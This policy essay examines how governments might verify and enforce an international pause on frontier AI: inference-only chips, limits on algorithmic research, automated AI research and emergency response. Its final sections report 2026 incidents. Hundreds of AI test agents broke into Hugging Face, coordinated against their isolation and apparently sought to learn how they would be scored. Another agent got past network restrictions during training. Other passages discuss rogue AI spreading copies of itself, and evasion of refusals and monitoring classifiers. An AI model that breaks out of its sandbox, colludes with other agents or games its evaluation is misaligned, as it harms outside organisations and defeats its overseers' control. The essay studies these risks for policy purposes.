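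### How big a cheat would have to be

Fithian says any discussion of verification has to start with how large a violation would have to be. By his account, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A government that wanted to build a model well beyond Astra would need a fleet at least that large, and would have to use it while pretending to do something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

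This standard is much looser than MIRI's. If Astra's chips had been H100s, training it would have taken 12 to 18 million chip-days, and newer chips would do more work in the same time. The upper limit in MIRI's draft is about 11,700 chip-days. The Berkeley researchers are therefore looking for violations at least a thousand times larger, which makes verification easier. They can accept a larger limit because they want to stop the frontier from advancing, whereas MIRI wants to prevent anyone from training even 2025-level models.

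Better algorithms would reduce this advantage. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, and a cheater wants a model that would have needed ten times Astra's training compute when the pause began. After five or six years, 1,000 H100s could train it in a year. MIRI's researchers aren't sure a search would find a site of that size. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that cheating could become easier to hide.

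The plan does remove one source of instability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that decides to cheat would need less time each year to reach the frozen frontier, even if neither side has broken a rule yet. A hardwired pause would freeze and then shrink the stock of training chips, provided the new chips really can't be used for training.

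### Could owners use inference chips for training?

Scher and Thiergart doubted this in 2024. They named three products made for inference: Amazon's Inferentia, Groq's chips and a planned chip called Sohu. They warned that owners could probably repurpose some current inference chips without much effort, and one programmer had already described training on Inferentia in a blog post. They thought other inference chips, which perform operations in a fixed order, might be useless enough for training. But an agreement would give governments a strong reason to find ways around such limits.

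How bad at training a chip has to be depends on the limit that governments are enforcing. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each with 5% of an H100's arithmetic speed and no other obstacle to training, would need seven to ten years to match Astra's training, but it would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days. Such chips might therefore be enough for the Berkeley plan in its early years, but they would do little to enforce MIRI's limit. Even the Berkeley plan would need their numbers to stay modest, because a million of them could repeat Astra's training in 8 to 12 months, and a world that ran all its AI on such chips would have many millions. The chips would also have to refuse unapproved weights, which brings back the questions about tampering and hidden flaws.

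### Could inference alone be dangerous?

Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training their successors. People could still get more out of existing models, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways, including having a model reason at length before it answers, combining several models, giving a model tools and a program that keeps it working on a task, and asking it the same thing many times.

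If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A pause that makes inference cheaper every year also makes those attempts cheaper. The AI-enabled cyberattacks that made a pause seem thinkable in autumn 2026 came from models that already existed, and a hardwired pause would let such models keep running unless the approval process excluded them.

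Inference can also contribute to later training. In *Ban the H20*, Somala describes a loop in which reasoning models write high-quality material, developers train new models on it, and those models write better material. Inference-only chips would interrupt the loop at the training step, but the material would still accumulate. Anyone with a hidden training cluster could use it during the pause, and everyone could use it afterward. AI systems running on permitted chips might also help discover more efficient training methods, which would shorten the time before a small cluster became dangerous.

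Approving models one by one would address some of this, but someone would have to judge how dangerous a model could become with ten or a hundred times as much computation per answer. Tests using today's amounts of computation can't fully settle that.

### Replacing the installed chips

Scher and Thiergart estimated that inference-only hardware would take one to four years to develop, and factories would then have to make enough of it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip plant takes about two years, although a plant could probably switch designs faster if it kept the same manufacturing process.

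Rapid growth in AI compute would shorten the time needed to replace existing chips. If the world's AI compute is growing tenfold every two years, as in the forecast MIRI's team cited, companies installed about 68% of it in the last year. Factories producing at last year's rate could replace all of it in about a year and a half. With development time, the total is roughly two and a half to five and a half years, or a quarter to a half of the planned pause.

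Governments would have to decide whether factories could keep making training chips until the new design was ready. If production continued, the stock would be about three times as large after one year and a hundred times as large after four. If it stopped at once, AI companies would have to serve growing demand with ageing chips, and prices would rise. The proposal's logic requires stopping early, so most of the economic cost would come before any of the new chips arrived.

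During those years the pause would depend on the same inspections and outside monitoring as any other Halt. Fithian acknowledges this. He thinks the verification tools will take some time to become reliable, and until then he relies on the size of a frontier training run. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

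### Objections to the pause

Some of the main criticisms came before the October paper, in response to the executives who called for a slowdown. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is six months behind the leaders. He argues that a freeze would keep it there and that customers would go to whoever had the best model when the freeze began. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, makes the same complaint about a private slowdown among the big developers.

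The hardwired pause would make this worse in one respect, since the approved models might be built into the chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, and say regulation would have to stop them from exploiting that position. They don't describe this regulation in the op-ed. Governments could cap prices or require developers to license their models, and they have more experience with both than with verifying chips.

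They are blunter about the complaint that their plan would slow AI down: "That, of course, is the point." They also argue that the United States and China would be dealing with each other for many years, so a government tempted to defect for a quick advantage would have to weigh it against losing the agreement. Holliday still thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If new chips worked, they might address Amodei's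 fear of being overtaken, but they would not affect whether AI development is safe enough to continue.

Others doubt that an agreement needs new chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to buildings and the right to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would use the companies' existing monitoring systems. They could enforce more specific rules than a chip can, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own. But each country would have to show the other nearly everything inside its leading AI companies. Inspections of known companies also wouldn't find a secret project, whereas limits on chip production would at least restrict the hardware available to one.

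### What exists in late 2026

| Technology | State | What is missing for a Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips specialised for inference | Products | Proof that owners can't train on them |
| Chips built for a single model | Products, with a small market | Frontier models, approval rules and large-scale production |
| Confidential computing | Product | Protection against a determined government |
| Location checks | Software in use with some customers | Coverage of older chips and unwilling owners |
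| Inference-only chips that inspectors could trust | Design | A working chip that outside experts have tried to defeat |
| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Design | The same, and a way for rivals to check how it was made |

Commercial demand has advanced inference-only hardware, the first row, without help from governments. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites new inference systems from Qualcomm, Nvidia's deal to license Groq's inference technology, and a contract worth more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of inference capacity. a16z's *How to win the largest market in AI*, an investor's account of Sohu's maker, Etched, says the company has hired more than 400 engineers, many of whom work on production. But customers are paying for speed and low cost, and have no reason to pay extra for a chip that can be shown never to train models. MIRI's Medium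 grade for inference-only hardware therefore still looks right.

The Low grade for hardware-enabled mechanisms is out of date for location reporting, at least where owners cooperate, but still holds for controls on what a chip may do. The second of the 2025 reports on flexible guarantees suggested that such mechanisms could be developed by 2027. Even then, a manufacturer would have to include the new processor in a chip design before it could reach data centres. The Chip Security Act gives manufacturers no reason to do so, since it calls for chips to report their location but doesn't restrict what they do.

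## How could research that makes dangerous AI easier to build be limited?

Limits on chips get weaker whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train a model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, it falls 243-fold in five years. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would then take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unregistered, could do that in nine days.

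To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the registration threshold to a third of its level every year, and within three years it would be below one chip. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to around two years of progress. Governments would anticipate a steady decline, but a jump might give them little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with few specialised chips, and limits on compute would do little to prevent that.

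The agenda's starred questions about algorithmic secrets and about levers other than compute and security respond to this problem.

### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. For modern models, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), work linked to the research organisation Epoch AI. That paper places models on a common scale of capability, which makes it possible to measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, or how quickly capability rises for a fixed amount of compute.

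Scher got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, plotted the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line through those models gives a yearly rate of progress. The median rate was 16-fold and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but individual rates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Scher expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold.

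These figures measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how many fewer resources it takes to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Developers can catch up quickly through distillation, in which a strong model writes training material for a smaller one. Progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to learn from, may be slower.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the huge spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that developers of newer models had trained them to do well on benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and his forecast for one benchmark score implied roughly a 13-fold fall in a year.

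Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving its author's personal view, collects estimates of yearly progress with error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Many of the estimates falsely assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The author's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

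| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the figure describes | Fall after two years | Fall after five years | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run to shrink to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 9-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Modern models, from benchmarks | 36-fold | 7,800-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | A best guess that includes post-training | 100-fold | 100,000-fold | 2 years |
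| 16-fold | Catch-up, median | 256-fold | 1 million-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | Catch-up, weighted average | 3,600-fold | 780 million-fold | 1.1 years |

The highest rates can't continue for long. After five years of 60-fold progress a year, one H100 could train a model equivalent to DeepSeek-V3 in about four seconds. But even one or two years of such progress would matter to a government choosing a limit on training. The catch-up rate shows how soon a small group might copy a dangerous model that already exists, so it matters more the later a Halt begins. The frontier rate is more relevant to superintelligence, which nobody has built.

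### Would progress continue without large experiments?

Some of the measured progress may have depended on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows with scale. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, it would need over 20,000 times less at 10²³ FLOP. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

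Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that, if this account is right, the apparent gains would have been much smaller had developers not kept increasing their compute. A Halt that froze the size of training runs would then slow algorithmic progress too, even without a ban on research.

But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter also suggests that better training data accounts for much of the progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A limit on the size of training runs wouldn't prevent such gains.

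Small experiments can also be productive. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in a day and a half. Such an experiment is below the draft's thresholds for registering chips and monitoring training, so only a ban on the research itself would cover it.

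A researcher with eight chips can't run large experiments, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret laboratory might therefore have plenty of promising ideas and no way to tell which were good. Scher says it isn't publicly known how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. Knowing this would show how much the chip limits already slow dangerous research and how much more a research ban would need to slow it.

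### What the draft agreement forbids

Little work on restricting AI research seems to exist outside MIRI. Barnett and Scher made the same point in 2025 about levers other than compute. The most detailed treatments are two articles in MIRI's draft agreement and Scher's 2026 paper on verifying compliance with them. Work from outside MIRI includes the estimates of progress and the methods Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 for checking what data a developer used to train a model. *A Narrow Path* and the AI Frontiers proposal for inspectors would restrict AI systems that improve AI.

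The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to get around the limits on training compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The chip research is on the list because more efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide, and because a new manufacturing method could create a supply of chips that nobody tracks. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

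A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It could also change the boundaries of restricted research, under the same veto and emergency-change rules that apply to the training limits. Member countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or hosting it on their chips. This is meant to prevent a company in one country from hiring a researcher in a second to use chips in a third.

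Each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations whose legal work resembled banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and one of them could have an important idea.

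### How inspectors might catch forbidden research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a research ban. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most important for detecting secret projects. An agreement could reward informants, as an American programme for reporting financial crime does. That programme offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

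Known organisations could register their research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but anyone who did forbidden work would also have had to evade the register, and so could not excuse it as an accident. The technical body would then review results before publication. Scher suggests that AI systems could do much of this checking, and also read an organisation's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to confirm that the system had received all the code and that nobody had manipulated the system.

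One of the more promising measures is to have inspectors check the code for each sizeable training run for methods that aren't on an approved list. A group that discovers a better method on a few hidden chips will probably want to use it on many more, but testing it at scale would be difficult because most large data centres would be monitored under a Halt. If inspectors found a new method, it would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This wouldn't catch a government with a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

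Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, since investors would leave and most researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a threefold improvement would take 10 to 100 years instead of one. Fixed limits on training would then last far longer, but the few people who kept working might well be unusually talented or have government backing.

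### Keeping methods and models secret

Governments could also try to stop existing knowledge from spreading. AI companies already publish less than they used to, for commercial reasons. Barnett and Scher suspect that protecting the companies' methods from theft has received even less attention than protecting model weights. They suggest looking at how governments protected secrets in the Manhattan Project and at the secure rooms used for classified work. They also ask whether employees should have to report foreign travel.

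Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes, and a company can watch for somebody copying that much data. A valuable training method might take five minutes to explain, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Scher expects secrecy to delay a covert project at first, perhaps by leaving it dependent on public research that is several months behind. But secrecy wouldn't show other governments that the project had made no progress after that initial delay.

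Stolen weights pose a different danger because a thief can use the model at once. Barnett and Scher want AI developers to reach SL5, a security level designed to resist the strongest attacks by leading states, and say developers fall far short of it.

Secrecy could also hinder verification. Barnett and Scher ask whether strong security might do harm by preventing other countries from seeing what a project is doing. Inspectors can't recognise a new method unless they know the old ones, so companies would have to show the technical body some of their best secrets. Each disclosure would be another chance for a leak, and the body would become an attractive target for spies.

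### What the precedents achieved

The United States has several laws for keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets government agencies impose secrecy orders on patent applications, which bar inventors from publishing their inventions and may take away their right to use them. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography. But the act applies only once someone seeks a patent, after the research is finished, so it doesn't cover a method that a company keeps secret. Until 1996, the government also used arms export rules to hold back private use of cryptography. Phones now have encryption built in, so those controls delayed its spread at most.

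Under the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. This is close to what MIRI would need for AI. But the doctrine's legal basis is uncertain. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

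Secrecy also didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building nuclear weapons after other countries had them. Most countries haven't built them, but it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed, because a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials, but early experiments don't need many chips.

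Another approach is to pay experts to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. It showed that recent enemies could run such a scheme together. Its effect on the spread of weapons is much harder to establish, since nobody knows how many scientists would have gone to work for another country without it.

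AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but there are few of them. Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, about the price of 160,000 H100s. That seems cheap for a government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone. Paying them would not stop researchers who believe in the work or whose own government orders them to continue.

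Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists shared a concern about the risks, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues treat all these precedents as evidence that governments and scientists can adopt such measures, but not as proof that the measures would work for AI.

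### Objections to restricting research

The draft would make some ideas illegal to investigate, and officials would question people about their work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They say they support it only because limits on compute wouldn't be enough. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, though these might have to be fairly broad within AI.

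Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse powers such as tracking researchers. They argue that the current course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something they think unlikely. Even with the safeguards that Scher and colleagues suggest, an authoritarian member state could use the rules as a pretext to watch its scientists.

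A second difficulty is that the definitions are vague. The draft prohibits research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, but nobody knows which research would do so. Better mathematical optimisation, for example, could help engineers design bridges and also make AI training cheaper. The draft relies on officials to answer researchers' questions and update the rules. Scher's paper leaves out the question of what to restrict, and he admits that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Cautious universities might therefore abandon a good deal of research that is legal.

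Safety research might suffer too. Researchers who want to make models obey instructions or reveal their reasoning often have to train them, and a method that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful. The draft's article on research explicitly exempts work on specific applications but doesn't mention safety. Safety researchers could still study existing models and, with approval, train modest ones. But MIRI wants a Halt largely to give them time to solve alignment, so it would need to say more clearly what they may do. Scher warns that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the restrictions badly.

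### When AI systems do the research

Most of these measures rely on people doing the research, because people can report a crime, take another job or go to prison. The agenda acknowledged that AI might make human experts largely obsolete. By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing much of the leading developers' research, although people still directed it.

Scher explains that secret projects become harder to detect once AI systems can do the research. As long as human experts are essential, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. Once AI systems can replace the experts, it needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. There are then no experts to interview or pay off, and fewer people who might reveal the project.

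By a rough calculation, such a project could run on just 16 H100 chips. If a model with 100 billion weights is good enough to do useful research, those chips could run 200 copies of it continuously, each writing 20 tokens per second. This total of about 4,000 tokens per second assumes the chips use only 5% of their arithmetic capacity, as is typical when generating text. The same chips could instead run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in about 18 hours. They couldn't do both at full speed, and a frontier model might need far more memory. But the draft's threshold of 16 chips was chosen to slow large training runs, and it offers much less protection against automated research.

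AI research done by AI systems could also accelerate, if better methods produced better AI researchers. The main uncertainty is how much progress additional research brings. If doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, progress can accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's newsletter reports estimates both above and below that threshold. Its author thinks older analyses underestimated the rate of progress, which would make acceleration more likely than they suggested, but also ignored methods that help only with more compute, which would make it less likely.

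One response is to train models to refuse to do AI research. Barnett and colleagues graded this High for readiness in 2025 because developers can easily add AI research to the list of things their models should refuse, but getting models to keep the rule is much harder. Scher and colleagues note that people can get current models to produce forbidden answers with carefully worded requests, and that anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop the rule. Barnett and Scher also suggest *unlearning*, which tries to remove the relevant knowledge from a model, but Scher says all these methods still have serious robustness problems.

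Data centres could instead monitor what models are asked to do. Companies already run classifiers to detect requests about biological weapons, for example, and could extend them to AI research. Proving to a foreign government that the classifiers covered every chip would be much harder. Users could disguise their requests, and the classifiers would have to process everyone's conversations, an intrusion that many of the verification schemes for chips were designed to avoid. However, Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers.

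Governments could also restrict chips to a list of approved models. Scher thinks it would be better still to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. An agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But no current test can establish the most a model can do.

Such rules would come too late for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably weren't capable enough to contribute much to that research, so their draft could let companies keep running them. If a Halt began now, the participating countries would have to reconsider that permission and might have to withdraw some models that people already use.

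## What would lead governments to call a halt, and how would they act in an emergency?

A Halt would require governments to build controls on chips and research, and most show little sign of doing so. A serious AI accident might quickly change their minds, but they would also have to deal with the accident. Two of the agenda's starred questions are therefore how to win support for an Off Switch and what developers and governments should do in an AI emergency. In 2026, a real incident raised both questions in practice.

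### Making the case in advance

Barnett and Scher suggest explaining the risks to officials and the public, building harmless demonstrations of what dangerous models can do, and keeping a database of cases in which AI products misbehaved. They also want to know what objections decision-makers will have. Better communication may answer some of these, but Barnett and Scher expect others to be legitimate and to require changes to the plan.

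One research question is which words to use and which to avoid, and the name "Off Switch" is already a problem. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canadian members of parliament that "branding is hard", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and explained that building an Off Switch wouldn't shut down all AI development. He conceded that the political will for strict limits certainly didn't exist yet, but called the ability to impose them essential.

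American politicians use the similar term "kill switch" for something much smaller. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to be able to shut them down, but would let the companies decide whether to do so. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in September. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A single objection defeats such a request, so the Senate did not vote on the bill itself. Even if the bill passed, a shutdown would stop only one company's product, and a competitor or another country could keep training something more dangerous.

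The public seems more worried than politicians. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But someone who wants safety rules may not want a decades-long moratorium, and telling a pollster that AI should slow down requires no sacrifice.

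### Warning shots

A warning shot might do more than any argument to lead governments to call a halt. Barnett and Scher's examples include a small disaster, an AI that slowly accumulates resources, and an AI that tries to do something its developers didn't want and fails. They warn that evidence some people find convincing sometimes doesn't persuade others at all. A model that lies during a test might alarm an engineer, while a minister might not care until a hospital loses power. They therefore ask which events would matter to which decision-makers.

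Waiting for an accident to prompt a halt is a bad plan if the first serious one might be too severe to recover from. Barnett and Scher ask whether researchers could produce convincing warnings under controlled conditions, for instance with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. But the more artificial a demonstration is, the easier it is to dismiss, because a sceptic can say that the model only did what its trainers taught it.

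They also worry that governments will learn too little, and respond with "shallow, local patches" instead of changing how they govern AI. They suggest studying how governments reacted to past disasters. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt conventions on warning one another about accidents and helping with the response. They were much slower to agree to stop using nuclear power. Italians voted against it the following year, but most countries that had reactors kept running them.

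### Containing a runaway system

In an appendix to their July 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of measure for an emergency, such as a data centre running a rogue AI or a criminal using AI for a large cyberattack. They don't rate how ready these measures are.

The first is to find the computers running the AI. Investigators might trace its internet address, or recognise its writing from a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern some developers can put in a model's output. If the AI were in only a few data centres, somebody could switch them off. Barnett and colleagues think finding every copy could be effectively impossible if it had spread to many hacked home computers.

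The second is to slow its spread. A rogue AI would need computing power and money, so cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check that each customer was a real person. Security teams could also look for software flaws in advance, and governments could urge people not to cooperate with it.

Tracing and identity checks would reinforce each other, as contact tracing and distancing do in an epidemic. Suppose each running copy sets up r new copies a day, and investigators need L days on average to find a copy and switch it off. Each copy then produces

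R = r × L

new ones before it stops. The outbreak shrinks if R is less than 1 and grows if R is more than 1. If a copy manages to rent a new server every five days, investigators have to find copies in less than five days on average. If identity checks mean that it succeeds only once in fifty days, they have almost fifty. A clever AI would change its behaviour to avoid them, so the real problem is harder than the formula suggests.

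A model with 100 billion parameters is far too big to run on an ordinary gaming card, so it would have to rent servers, compress itself or spread each copy over several machines. Checks at cloud companies would therefore be especially useful against the largest models.

Barnett and colleagues also list some last-resort measures for an AI that has spread beyond data centres, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons. They don't know whether any would work, and the harm could be horrifying. In an interview with Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, described a possible AI disaster in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. A government that cut off that many people for that long to stop an AI would cause the same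 disaster itself. It would have to be very sure that the alternative was worse, and it might have only hours to decide.

The fourth kind of measure is a circuit breaker, which stops one failure from causing others. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and power grids and supply chains could have similar protection. Governments could justify circuit breakers even if they thought rogue AI was science fiction, because ordinary accidents cause cascading failures too.

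Barnett and Scher add that there should be more than one independent way to switch off a data centre, and that countries' cyber forces could practise together. The chip register that a Halt requires would also help, since officials can't act quickly if they first have to find out who owns a building.

### Who has a plan?

Other researchers had begun working on this before the agenda came out. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper, looked at how the US federal government could detect and prepare for threats such as a loss of control, using lessons from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics. At RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advised governments to strengthen the protection of model weights and algorithmic techniques, and urged both governments and developers to foster a better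 safety culture. These recommendations would help prevent an emergency, but officials also need to know how to respond to one.

RAND has rehearsed the response to an AI emergency in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and have to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Barnett and Scher had suggested war games to work out the design of an Off Switch. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find gaps in planning, such as participants not knowing who may order a data centre to close.

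The law has mostly dealt with assessing and reporting risks. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk. According to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

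*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A local official would still need to know which systems to shut down and who could authorise it.

A rogue AI could also cross borders within minutes. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests giving existing international bodies ready-made procedures so that they don't have to wait for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would help governments share information, but the board has no power to make a company switch off its computers.

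### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks without a person supervising each step. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

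An emergency plan triggered by the developer noticing a problem would have started a week after the attack. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That wouldn't help if the developer hadn't detected the incident.

As Barnett and Scher had feared, people disagreed about what the incident meant. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to find and exploit security flaws, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the agents had merely carried out their assignment too well. But the test wasn't supposed to include attacks on a real company or secret coordination among hundreds of agents. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. The incident is worrying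 evidence of how far AI systems may go in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't show that these agents were trying to take power.

Even so, Wiblin thinks the incident did more to build support for action in Congress than anything except the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Coxon had warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". In the same month, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

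### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training for several weeks.

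On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a much wider pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work within days when it is frightened enough. They also show that a response can easily become the local patch that Barnett and Scher warn about, since the September incident came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to resume, and its competitors didn't have to stop.

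### Pacing, and a voluntary accord

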